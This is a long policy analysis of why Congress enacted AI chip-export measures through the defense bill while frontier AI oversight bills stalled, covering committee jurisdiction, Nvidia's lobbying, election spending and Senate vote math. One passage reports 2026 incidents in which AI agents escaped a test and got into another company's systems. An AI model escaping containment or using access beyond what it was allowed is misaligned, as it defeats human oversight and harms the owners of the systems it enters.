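Whether an AI measure was attached to the defense bill partly explains whether it became law, but some attached measures failed and some others became law without the defense bill.

Congress can pass technology legislation without attaching it to the defense bill. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, a freestanding law that requires websites to remove intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones, within 48 hours of a valid request. The House passed it 409 to 2. Congress has also used other must-pass bills, such as the April 2024 foreign aid package that included the law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a ban.

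Proposing a measure for the annual defense bill does not guarantee that it will become law. The fiscal 2026 act left out both the GAIN AI Act and preemption of state AI laws. Even measures with an obvious defense purpose can be left out. The final text did not renew two small-business research programs that many defense companies use (Wilson, 2025, *FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*).

The investment limits and the GAIN AI Act were both considered for the fiscal 2026 defense bill, but only the investment limits survived negotiations. They mostly gave a firmer legal basis to an existing program. The White House and Nvidia fought GAIN, which would have created a new obstacle to chip sales.

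In September 2025, Akin listed the Chip Security Act and the Remote Access Security Act among the bills missing from the House's version. By December 2026, the negotiated text included a version of the Chip Security Act and a remote-access rule. The legislative vehicle was the same in both years, so it can't explain the change. The committees' approval, the smuggling cases and a quieter White House are more likely explanations.

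The defense bill does provide a way around the shortage of floor time, and the two smaller bills that passed one chamber suggest how much that could help. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act with 94 percent of the votes cast, and the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act without objection. Neither has had a vote in the other chamber. Inclusion in the defense bill could easily decide whether popular bills like these become law. It helps much less when a bill has a powerful opponent, because negotiators can quietly drop that bill to protect the rest of the package.

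Counting enacted provisions also overstates how much the legislative vehicle helps a measure become law. Leaders mostly attach measures they expect to survive, and many of the AI provisions were instructions to the Pentagon that hardly anyone opposed. A controversial bill would not do as well just because its sponsors filed it as an amendment.

### Could an oversight law use it?

The subject of a frontier AI law would not keep it out of the defense bill. The Export Control Reform Act was itself part of a defense act. The fiscal 2021 defense act, enacted over President Trump's veto, included the Corporate Transparency Act, which required millions of ordinary companies to report their owners. The fiscal 2027 text would keep Chinese vehicles out of the American market until at least 2042 and require planes to carry anti-collision technology, according to Shepardson and Freifeld.

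The aviation measure is the closest parallel because it is a domestic safety rule for private companies. Lawmakers drafted it after the deadliest US air crash in more than two decades, and they had a fairly specific remedy to write into law. Frontier AI has had its own incidents, but sponsors of the AI oversight bills still disagree about who should test models and when the government could stop one.

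That disagreement is a bigger obstacle than the choice of which larger bill would carry the legislation. A committee had already debated and amended the text of the chip bills before the December negotiations. No committee has done that for any of the current frontier AI bills, so negotiators would have to settle the bills' hardest questions in private, in a few weeks, while also finishing the rest of a trillion-dollar defense policy bill. They could easily leave the subject for next year instead.

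Congress could more easily fit in a narrower measure that requires any frontier developer selling to the Pentagon to report serious incidents and let outside experts test its models. This would build on the contract standards in the fiscal 2026 act and could fall within the Armed Services Committees' jurisdiction. It could also reach some of the largest developers, since Google and xAI already supply AI to the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform.

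A contract rule covers only companies that want the contract. It might also cover only the product the Pentagon buys and miss an unreleased model that escapes during a test. Congress could extend the condition to all of a supplier's frontier models, but a broader condition would look more like general AI regulation and attract more opposition.

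## Which committees control chip exports and AI safety

Both chambers assign bills to committees by subject, using the lists in House Rule X and Senate Rule XXV. Chip-export bills go to Foreign Affairs in the House and Banking in the Senate because the rules give those committees export controls. Neither rule lists artificial intelligence, so where an AI safety bill goes depends on how its sponsors write it. One that sets rules for Pentagon contractors, for example, could go through the Armed Services Committees.

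In practice, each chamber's parliamentarian decides where a bill goes. The Senate sends it to the committee responsible for its predominant subject. In the House, the Speaker names a primary committee and can add others, which consider only the parts in their own areas.

| What the bill mainly does | House committee | Senate committee |
|---|---|---|
| Controls exports | Foreign Affairs | Banking |
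| Puts duties on companies that sell AI | Energy and Commerce | Commerce |
| Gives work to the Commerce Department's standards institute | Science | Commerce |
| Gives work to the Energy Department's civilian laboratories | Science | Energy and Natural Resources |
| Lets people sue, or creates a crime | Judiciary | Judiciary |
| Gives powers to the Department of Homeland Security | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
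| Governs military use or purchases | Armed Services | Armed Services |

A committee's name does not always show which bills it handles. House Judiciary has a subcommittee with "Artificial Intelligence" in its title, but the Future of Life Institute's *The Staffer’s Guide to Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) lists the subcommittee's subjects as the federal courts, copyright, patents, trademarks and information technology. A bill on testing frontier models would not normally go there.

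### Two bills, two routes

The House referred its version of the Chip Security Act to the Foreign Affairs Committee, and the Senate referred its version to the Banking Committee. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would carry out the bill, but the Senate did not refer it to the Commerce Committee. It went to Banking because it adds a condition to chip exports, and Banking handles export controls regardless of which department runs them.

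This arrangement leaves two Senate committees, Banking and Commerce, overseeing different parts of the Commerce Department. In December 2026, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, had to ask the chairs of both committees for a joint hearing with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026).

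The Senate referred the Hawley–Blumenthal evaluation bill to the Commerce Committee, presumably because most of the text is about what AI companies must do before they release a model. The bill would put its testing program in the Energy Department, so it might instead have gone to the Energy and Natural Resources Committee. Neither Hawley nor Blumenthal sits on Commerce, so they could not vote or offer amendments if the committee held a markup.

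If a House member introduced the same text, the Speaker could easily send it to two committees, Energy and Commerce for the duties on companies and Science for the work at the laboratories. The FRONTIER Act went to both. One committee might approve its part of the bill while the other did nothing. But the Speaker can give the second committee a deadline, and the Rules Committee can bring a bill to the floor without waiting for that committee, so a shared referral is mainly a problem for bills that House leaders don't want to help.

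### Choosing an agency also chooses a committee

Romney's group listed four possible oversight bodies in its 2024 framework, and at least three Senate committees could have had jurisdiction, depending on which body was chosen. The Banking Committee handles the review of foreign investment, so it would have had a good claim to a bill creating a similar group for AI. It would also have had a claim if BIS were put in charge. A bill giving oversight to the Commerce Department's standards institute would have belonged to the Commerce Committee, and one giving it to the Energy Department might have gone to Energy and Natural Resources. A bill creating a new agency could have gone to Commerce or to Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, which handles government organization. The senators chose a new office in the Commerce Department, and their bill went to the Commerce Committee.

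Other sponsors have chosen an agency that their own committee oversees. The Future of AI Innovation Act would authorize CAISI, the testing group inside the standards institute (Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Hickenlooper, Bipartisan Senators Reintroduce Bill to Accelerate AI Innovation, Strengthen U.S. Leadership*, 2026). The current version of the bill, *S. 3952* (U.S. Senate, 2026), went to the Commerce Committee on February 26, 2026, and all four of its original sponsors sit on that committee.

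A bill's choice of agency usually affects its committee referral more than its penalties do. Fines tend to fall under the committee that handles the duties they enforce. A new crime can bring in House Judiciary, but the FRONTIER Act includes prison terms and was not referred to that committee.

A right to sue can strongly affect which committee gets a bill if it is the bill's main point. The liability bill that Hawley announced in September 2026 would probably go to Judiciary, where he and Blumenthal both sit. That would give them more influence over it than they have over their evaluation bill. But focusing on liability to reach a friendlier committee would mean giving up the evaluation bill's pre-release tests.

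The legal tool a bill uses can determine which committee receives it. The ENFORCE Act dealt with much the same dangers as Romney's bill, but it went to House Foreign Affairs because it used export licenses. Because it relied on export controls, it could do little about a model that an American company released only to American customers.

A measure about chips can go to a committee other than the export committees. Roll Call's *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025) reports that Senators Chris Coons and Tom Cotton proposed a resolution in November 2025 in favor of keeping advanced AI chips from China. The resolution, the U.S. Senate's *S.Res. 490* (2025), went to the Foreign Relations Committee. It was a statement about America's position in the world and would not have changed export law.

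### How much does fragmentation explain?

In the previous Congress, a bipartisan House task force on AI had 24 members from 20 committees, according to PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments and technology. That shows wide interest in AI among members, but only a handful of those committees could claim jurisdiction over a bill on frontier models.

In the Senate, fragmentation among committees looks like a weak explanation for the lack of an oversight law. Romney's bill, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the Future of AI Innovation Act all went to Commerce, so a single chair could have scheduled a markup of any of them while it was pending. The committee has approved AI bills before, including an earlier version of the innovation act and, in the previous Congress, the VET AI Act. Senator Hickenlooper's office says the VET AI Act would have the standards institute write guidelines for outside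 evaluators who check how companies develop and test AI, and guidelines are much easier to agree on than duties backed by fines.

The Senate's bipartisan safety talks are further evidence that merging committees would not resolve disagreements between senators on the same committee. The talks had stalled by September 29, when it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. These were apparently the negotiations involving Majority Leader John Thune and two Commerce members, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. A week later, Cantwell, who also sits on Commerce, published a separate framework that includes a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

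Fragmented committee jurisdiction probably makes it harder to settle which agency should test AI models. The choice of agency largely determines which committee will oversee the testing for years, so chairs have a reason to care about it apart from which agency would do the job best. Sponsors of chip bills mostly avoid this dispute because BIS already handles export controls and two committees already oversee that work.

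But when only one committee in each chamber handles export controls, its chair has a lot of power. The House passed versions of the Remote Access Security Act in 2024 and 2026, and neither seems to have had a vote in the Senate Banking Committee. In December 2026, negotiators on the defense bill still wanted the Banking chair's approval before including the chip measures. The sponsor of an oversight bill might be able to rewrite it so that it goes to another committee, but a bill that changes export licensing will almost always go to Banking.

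The Senate can take a bill away from a committee by unanimous consent, as it did with the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, but any senator, including the chair, can object.

### Proposals for a new AI committee

Several Democrats wanted a new panel for the Congress that begins in January 2027. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked both party leaders for a bipartisan select committee, according to his office's *Gallego Urges Senate Leadership to Establish Bipartisan Senate Select Committee*. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy, Keith (2026) reported on September 29 in *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*.

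The idea then became part of the contest between Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen to lead the new Democratic majority. On November 19, John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to both candidates. He suggested a select committee with "the power and resources" to help the Senate keep up with AI, and said it could complement the existing committees (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee of House and Senate members. He argued that AI affects every standing Senate committee and that the new panel could consult a range of experts and develop legislation (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*). He also wanted to strengthen the existing committees' oversight and bring back the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions until 1995.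 Schumer won the race on December 1, and Van Hollen received 12 votes (Lee, 2026, *The Senators Who Voted for Van Hollen Over Schumer for Democratic Majority*).

#### Could it report a bill?

Hickenlooper's letter does not say whether the select committee could report bills to the full Senate. The word "develop" leaves this unclear for Van Hollen's joint committee too, since a panel can draft a bill and still have to send it to a standing committee for a vote.

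Only some select committees in Congress can report legislation. The Senate Intelligence Committee can, although it is formally a select committee. The House select committee on China can investigate and recommend but cannot report a bill, so it could not have approved the House version of the GAIN AI Act, which its chair, John Moolenaar, sponsored.

Most joint committees can only study issues. The best-known exception was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, established in 1946. Popli (2026), in *Slotkin Calls for Pause on Advanced AI Development, Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 7 that Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, wanted an AI safety committee modeled on it. The atomic energy committee had nine members from each chamber and could report bills to both, so the same people could shape the House and Senate versions. It had almost complete control of nuclear legislation.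 Critics came to think it was too fond of the industry it oversaw, and in 1977 Congress abolished it and divided its work among other committees. An AI committee with similar powers could act quickly, but AI companies could focus their lobbying on its members.

House members are also forming an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). A caucus has no formal power over bills, but it can help like-minded members agree on a bill before it reaches a committee.

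#### The 2002 homeland security committee

The House has used a select committee before to pass a bill when jurisdiction was divided among committees. In June 2002 it created a nine-member panel, chaired by Majority Leader Dick Armey, to assemble the bill establishing the Department of Homeland Security. Twelve standing committees with jurisdiction over parts of the bill had until July 12 to send recommendations, and the select committee decided which to accept. The House passed the bill on July 26, and President George W. Bush signed the final version in November.

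The panel worked because it could report a bill, had a deadline and included leaders of both parties. It also started from the President's proposal and had the urgency that followed the September 11 attacks. An AI committee would first have to choose among several competing plans.

Oversight of homeland security remained divided among many committees after Congress passed the Homeland Security Act in 2002. Two years later, the 9/11 Commission found that leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security answered to 88 committees and subcommittees. Similarly, a temporary AI committee might get a bill to the floor but leave several standing committees competing over the agency the bill created.

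#### Who would have to agree

The Senate could create a select committee by itself, but opponents could try to block the resolution by refusing to end debate. Hickenlooper wrote in his letter that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, which would leave them four votes short of the 60 needed to end debate. A joint committee would also need the House's agreement.

The Democrats who expect to lead committees may be just as hard to persuade. A select committee that could report AI bills would take many of those bills from Commerce, where Cantwell is in line to become chair. A select committee that could only study AI would threaten the chairs less, which may be why Hickenlooper described it as a complement to the existing committees. But it would also do less about bills stuck in those committees.

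Schumer seems to prefer working through those committees. A spokesperson told Newsweek in November that Schumer had spent months preparing an AI agenda for January with incoming Democratic chairs, Giella reported. He took a similar approach in 2023, when he expected each committee to contribute ideas on its own subjects, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Threat Unites Bipartisan Senate Group Helmed by Schumer*. The four senators leading that effort could only pass their recommendations to the committees, which then had to work out what was possible, Fortune (2024) reported.

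Much of the 2023 work took place in private meetings, including one with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* (Hickok and Rotenberg, 2026) called this a consequential mistake. Hickok and Rotenberg had objected to the off-the-record format in a letter to Schumer in June 2023. Their criticism applies to any new panel, because a select committee can also meet in private. A public markup would at least show which senators would vote for binding rules.

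## Lobbying over chip exports and AI oversight

Nvidia spent $640,000 on federal lobbying in 2024 and almost eight times as much in 2025, the year it helped defeat the GAIN AI Act. It kept spending at about the same rate in the first half of 2026, but three chip measures were in the final defense bill by December.

### What Nvidia spent

| Period | Nvidia's reported federal lobbying |
|---|---|
| December 2022 to December 2023 | About $600,000 |
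| 2024 | $640,000 |
| 2025 | $4.97 million |
| January to June 2026 | $2.54 million |

Nvidia returned to federal lobbying in December 2022 and had spent $6.19 million by the end of 2025, according to *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories* by Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics. Subtracting Issue One's figures for 2024 and 2025 from that total leaves about $600,000 for December 2022 through December 2023.

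Issue One put Nvidia's 2025 lobbying spending at $4.95 million, while *NVIDIA's China Chip Lobbying, Checked Against the Public Filings* (Pritchard, 2026) gave $4.97 million. The difference probably comes from the fourth quarter, which the data site Quiver Quantitative has listed at both $1.44 million and $1.46 million.

NVIDIA (2026) reported spending $1.29 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, and Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) put the company's second-quarter spending at $1.25 million. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found a 22 percent rise in the third quarter, but only for Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

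Nvidia still spends fairly little on lobbying for its size. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). That is more than Nvidia spent in all of 2025.

Nvidia's first-quarter report lists five in-house lobbyists. One was Representative Michael McCaul's legislative director until October 2023, when McCaul chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Another worked for Senator Amy Klobuchar, and a third worked in the first Trump White House. Legis1, which tracks lobbying, notes that two of the five had earlier lobbied for Intel and the Semiconductor Industry Association.

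Nvidia also uses outside lobbying firms. One of them, The Nickles Group, has reported $320,000 from Nvidia over four filings, according to Congress.wiki. According to U.S. Senate lobbying records, two firms took Nvidia on as a client in August 2025, a few weeks before Senator Jim Banks filed GAIN as an amendment.

The first-quarter report lists the Chip Security Act, the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Remote Access Security Act and the fiscal 2027 defense bill, but no bill on frontier AI oversight.

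### What the filings leave out

Each quarter, a company estimates its total lobbying costs and lists its lobbyists, the subjects and bills they worked on, and the parts of government they contacted. It doesn't have to divide the money among bills or say which ones it opposed.

Nvidia's $1.29 million in lobbying spending covered five subjects, including trade, energy and defense. Congress.wiki splits each filing evenly among its subjects, which would put $258,000 under trade and the same under defense. But the trade section lists three chip bills and the defense section lists none, so an even split is probably wrong.

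Banks claimed that Nvidia spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight GAIN, but that figure matches what Nvidia spent on all its federal lobbying in 2025, some of it before he filed the amendment. The "dozens" might include lobbyists at outside firms, but those firms' fees shouldn't be added to Nvidia's total, which is supposed to include them already.

Companies also lobby through trade associations. CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026) reported that Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, helped direct a nearly $10.5 million lobbying effort at the Semiconductor Industry Association, where he was a longtime board member. Pritchard could not trace $3.7 million of that total in public filings. A shareholder proposal published by ICCR, an investor group, urged Nvidia to disclose more about its lobbying, as some competitors do by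 reporting their trade association payments for lobbying.

Even complete figures would say little about access. A meeting between a chief executive and the President costs almost nothing.

### How Nvidia fought the chip bills

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, visited the White House and the Capitol on December 3, 2025. He told reporters outside the House Speaker's office that he was in town to "answer questions about AI", according to TTNews' *Nvidia's Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Lawmakers had already left GAIN out of the defense bill. On December 8, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China.

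The visit may well have helped with the H200, but Trump also had his own reasons. Teter told two House committees under oath that the administration wanted these sales to bring in more money for the Treasury. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) summarizes the transcript, which the committees released on December 7, 2026.

Teter also described how Nvidia had helped write the license terms:

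1. A senior Commerce Department official asked him to help work out terms for Chinese buyers.
2. He sent a draft to prospective buyers. The companies he consulted included ByteDance and Alibaba.
3. He put their edits into a proposal for the US government.
4. He joined a call with federal agencies about which conditions the buyers would accept.

Officials often ask companies whether a rule is workable, but in this case some of the advice came from the companies it was supposed to restrict. Lawmakers asked Teter about a reported Nvidia proposal to apply some customer-screening requirements only to purchases of $1 billion or more. He said he couldn't recall the final threshold but that detailed checks on smaller users might have led cloud companies to reject the terms.

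*Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* (Gooding, 2026) reported that the chairs of the two committees, Brian Mast and John Moolenaar, criticized Nvidia for helping companies like Alibaba negotiate security conditions. Nvidia's lobbying report for that quarter shows only that it contacted the Commerce Department about export rules.

The Semiconductor Industry Association made the more technical arguments. It said chipmakers could not truthfully sign GAIN's certification, and it wanted a feasibility review before Congress required chip tracking. These positions served Nvidia's interests, but other chipmakers also had reasons to support them.

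#### The January influencer campaign

In January 2026, more than a dozen conservative accounts attacked the AI OVERWATCH Act within 27 hours of each other. Johnston (2026) pointed out in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* that their posts were suspiciously similar. Two contained the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". Some posts presented the Republican-led bill as a Democratic plan.

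Khawam noted that several of the accounts had ties to Influenceable, a public relations firm that had previously coordinated undisclosed paid political campaigns. Johnston did not identify who had paid for this campaign. Mast, the bill's sponsor, blamed Huang and his "paid minions". Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars in sales, which gave it a motive but is not evidence that it paid.

Johnston reports in *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* that similar posts against a Florida bill on data centers appeared a few weeks later. The two campaigns may or may not have had the same client. The first campaign had little visible effect on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which approved Mast's bill 42 to 2.

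### Nvidia's case for selling to China

The best argument for Nvidia's position is that companies with years of code written for its chips have a good reason to keep buying them. If Chinese companies can't get those chips, they will adapt their code to Huawei's. Other countries that adopt Chinese AI models might then buy the Chinese chips that run them best. The United States would have delayed China for a while but lost a market whose revenue could have paid for better American chips.

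Teter said Huang believed the H200 could help Nvidia compete with Huawei in China. Representative Rich McCormick, who later voted against the AI OVERWATCH Act, said the sales would let the United States "continue to be the standard", according to The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026).

Whether the delay is worth the cost depends on how long it lasts. Huang said in November 2025 that China would win the AI race, then said instead that it was "nanoseconds behind America". Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, disagreed, calling China's inability to make advanced chips at scale the main thing keeping it from overtaking the United States in AI. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a think tank that favors strict controls, published his testimony.

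Both could be partly right. Export controls may help Huawei over ten years while leaving Chinese developers short of computing power for the next three. Someone who expects the next few years of AI to matter most should give more weight to the shortage.

#### Did Nvidia change its mind?

By December 2026, Nvidia sounded more open to controls. Huang acknowledged smuggling, and the company began requiring some foreign customers to use its tracking software. Banks said Huang now claimed to support GAIN, though Huang did not recall saying so.

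By then, Nvidia had much less to lose by supporting GAIN, because the January rule on H200 sales already protected American orders in a similar way. Its position on the newer bills had apparently changed less. On September 30, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were asking the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill.

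### Who lobbied for the chip bills

TTNews reported that Microsoft and Amazon, two of Nvidia's largest customers, supported GAIN. Their dispute with Nvidia was partly commercial, since Nvidia wanted more buyers and the two companies wanted fewer competitors.

Security groups and conservative think tanks supported the chip bills for other reasons. FDD and American Compass endorsed the AI OVERWATCH Act, which American Compass called "how America First policy looks". Among AI safety groups, ARI backed GAIN and the CAIS Action Fund campaigned for chip tracking. Nvidia tried to use the safety groups' involvement against GAIN by linking the bill to "doomers", people who fear that AI could destroy humanity. The label was hard to apply to Banks, who promoted the bill on Steve Bannon's podcast.

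Some model developers also favored controls. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared selling advanced chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Khawam. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers that would use those chips, so it has both commercial and security reasons to oppose the sales.

### What companies want from an oversight law

The largest AI companies mostly say they want a federal law, but they disagree about what it should include. OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans differ over whether the government could block a model, while Meta and Google have argued for overriding state rules.

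Anthropic, which has supported some regulation, spent $1.97 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, more than either OpenAI or Nvidia. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was therefore exaggerating when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

How much of that money went toward oversight bills is unclear. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic that led to its models going offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Some of the company's record spending that quarter may have gone toward getting them back online. OpenAI also faced government delays to a model and reported lobbying on copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy.

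Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026). Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most. The total includes lobbying on much more than safety bills.

### Money in the 2026 elections

The largest sums went into election campaigns. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as it doesn't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. It raised more than $140 million in contributions and commitments to support candidates who favored "innovation-friendly" AI policy, according to *The Influence Machine*. Its donors included OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz.

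On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. That was about a seventh of Leading the Future's total, though Public First Action had other donors.

Leading the Future also funded a nonprofit, Build American AI. In May, The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) accused the nonprofit of spreading industry arguments through undisclosed influencer ads on TikTok and Instagram. The group campaigns against large technology companies, but it was citing a WIRED investigation. The title names OpenAI as a funder, although a donation from OpenAI's president is not necessarily a donation from OpenAI. Some of these ads targeted left-leaning audiences, while the posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act came from conservatives, and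 this evidence does not show that the same people paid for both.

Industry donors probably got less for their money than they hoped. Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that industry groups had done poorly and pro-safety groups well, but found that AI had decided few races. Democrats won both chambers by wide margins, so some candidates backed by either side probably won or lost for reasons unrelated to AI. The results are better evidence that the industry's $140 million could not buy a friendly Congress than that voters had demanded regulation.

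### Does lobbying explain the gap?

Chip bills may have got further than oversight bills because oversight had richer opponents. Nvidia spent about $5 million on lobbying in 2025, while Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft, which all develop AI models, spent a combined $53 million.

But the companies that spent more on lobbying lost the fight over GAIN. Microsoft supported the bill and spent about twice as much as Nvidia that year. Amazon, another supporter, spent $4.4 million in the third quarter alone, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025). Both companies lobby on many subjects and may have spent little of that money on GAIN, so their totals are a poor measure of how hard they lobbied for it.

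It is more useful to compare Nvidia's lobbying in 2025 and 2026. At its pace in the first half of 2026, Nvidia would have spent $5.08 million for the year, almost the same as in 2025. It again asked the administration for help, but this time White House officials do not seem to have called lawmakers on its behalf. Nvidia's lobbying probably worked in 2025 largely because the White House already agreed with the company.

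Several other things had changed by December 2026:

- **Evidence about Nvidia's customers:** In January, Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia had given technical support to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose model China's military later used, according to House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026). The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases followed.
- **Administration policy:** In June, officials blocked sales of controlled chips to Chinese companies outside mainland China, according to the House Select Committee on China (2026). It became harder to present the chip bills as an attack on Trump's policy.
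- **Huang's standing:** He resigned in November over his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, and Nvidia's board later reinstated him. By then many Republicans were also calling for tighter controls, as TPM's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* (2026) reported.
- **The measures:** The 2026 package left room for H200 sales and mainly banned chips that Nvidia was not yet allowed to sell to China. Nvidia therefore had less current business to protect.

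The Business Times gave the criticism of Huang much of the credit for the package, but the three measures were already in the Senate's package in July, months before he resigned.

Lobbying may also have changed the bills without stopping them. By December, negotiators had shortened the ban on Blackwell sales and softened the servicing rule for foreign toolmakers. Both changes benefited companies, but negotiators could also have made them to win over the White House or allied governments.

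The fight over state AI laws is a further problem for the lobbying explanation. The White House and some of the richest companies in the country backed a proposal to override those laws, but it was dropped from the defense bill in the same week of December 2025 as GAIN. In both cases, the side trying to keep a measure out of the bill won, and blocking a measure is usually easier than passing one.

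Opponents of AI oversight bills have an advantage because they only need to prevent a law. A company could do so by persuading a committee chair not to hold a vote, and its disclosure report might show only that it had contacted the Senate. But industry opposition can't fully explain why oversight bills have stalled. The FRONTIER Act offered companies some of the uniform national rules they wanted, yet it apparently never got a committee vote. Its sponsors and their colleagues openly disagreed about state laws and about who should test models, and the evidence for those disagreements is much stronger than the evidence for a successful lobbying campaign against the bill.

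## Conditions for a federal frontier AI law

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, but to enact a frontier AI law they will need some Republican votes in the Senate, and then either President Trump's signature or enough Republicans to override a veto. A serious incident, a deal over state laws, company support or public pressure could each help win those votes.

### Votes and the veto

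Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, counting two independents, and NBC News estimated that they would win the House 259 to 176, according to Stevenson, in *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?* If every member votes and all Democrats support a bill, they need:

- **To pass the House:** no Republicans, since 259 is 41 more than a majority
- **To end debate in the Senate:** 60 − 56 = 4 Republicans
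- **To override a veto:** 67 − 56 = 11 Republican senators and 290 − 259 = 31 Republican representatives

Finding four Republican senators to support a federal frontier AI law looks possible. Josh Hawley, Jerry Moran and John Kennedy of Louisiana have each sponsored a bill with binding duties for AI developers, and John Thune and Ted Cruz spent part of 2026 negotiating another bill. But these senators backed different bills, and one that satisfied Cruz on state laws might lose some Democrats.

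Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies gridlock, told Newsweek that a bill moderate enough to win four Republicans might attract a dozen or more, because few senators are near the middle. A dozen would be enough to override a veto. But Binder was discussing legislation in general, and voting for a bill is easier than voting to override a president from one's own party. Congress overrode only one of the ten vetoes Trump issued in his first term.

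Trump's position is a little less fixed than his language suggests. In mid-September he called himself "the only control or 'guardrails' that AI needs" (Colvin, 2026, *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*). He also blamed efforts to limit AI on a "SICK conspiracy" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*).

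Two weeks later, Trump and AI company leaders signed an accord that includes internal and external reviews of the technology, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no consequences for companies that break it, according to 商傳媒's *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026). So Trump has accepted outside review, but not a legal duty for companies to undergo it.

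Before the midterms, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). After the election, a White House spokeswoman said he was willing to work with Democrats, though not on what she called "radical left policies". Neither statement was about a particular AI bill, so sponsors can still try to find out what he would sign.

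### A serious incident

In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied how "focusing events" can push a neglected subject onto Congress's agenda. These events are sudden, rare and harmful, and officials and the public learn about them at nearly the same time. John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) argues that attention is often not enough, because major change usually needs a recognized problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics at the same moment, and such moments pass quickly.

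The AI test breakouts of 2026 led to bills but no law. After OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and got into Hugging Face's systems, members of both parties introduced bills on shutting down or tracking AI systems. In September the Senate blocked one of them, Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to give humans a way to shut a system down in an emergency. Late that month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI legislation Congress could plausibly pass before the election.

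The breakouts were weak focusing events because the public saw little damage. An incident with an unclear cause can also make people nervous without giving Congress a specific problem to fix. In November, a series of outages disrupted email, air travel and banking, and some people worried about AI and cyberattacks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said investigators had found no cyberattack.

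Garekar (2026) wrote in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that significant safety legislation was unlikely before a major incident. That seems right for the stronger proposals, but two older crises suggest that the result also depends on what Congress has already drafted.

#### The Dalkon Shield and medical devices

The Dalkon Shield was a contraceptive device that the drug company A.H. Robins began selling across the United States in 1971. Its string could carry bacteria into the uterus. Some users had severe infections or became infertile, and several died. The Food and Drug Administration could act against a dangerous device already on the market, but generally could not make a company prove that a device was safe before selling it. Robins stopped US sales in June 1974 at the agency's request.

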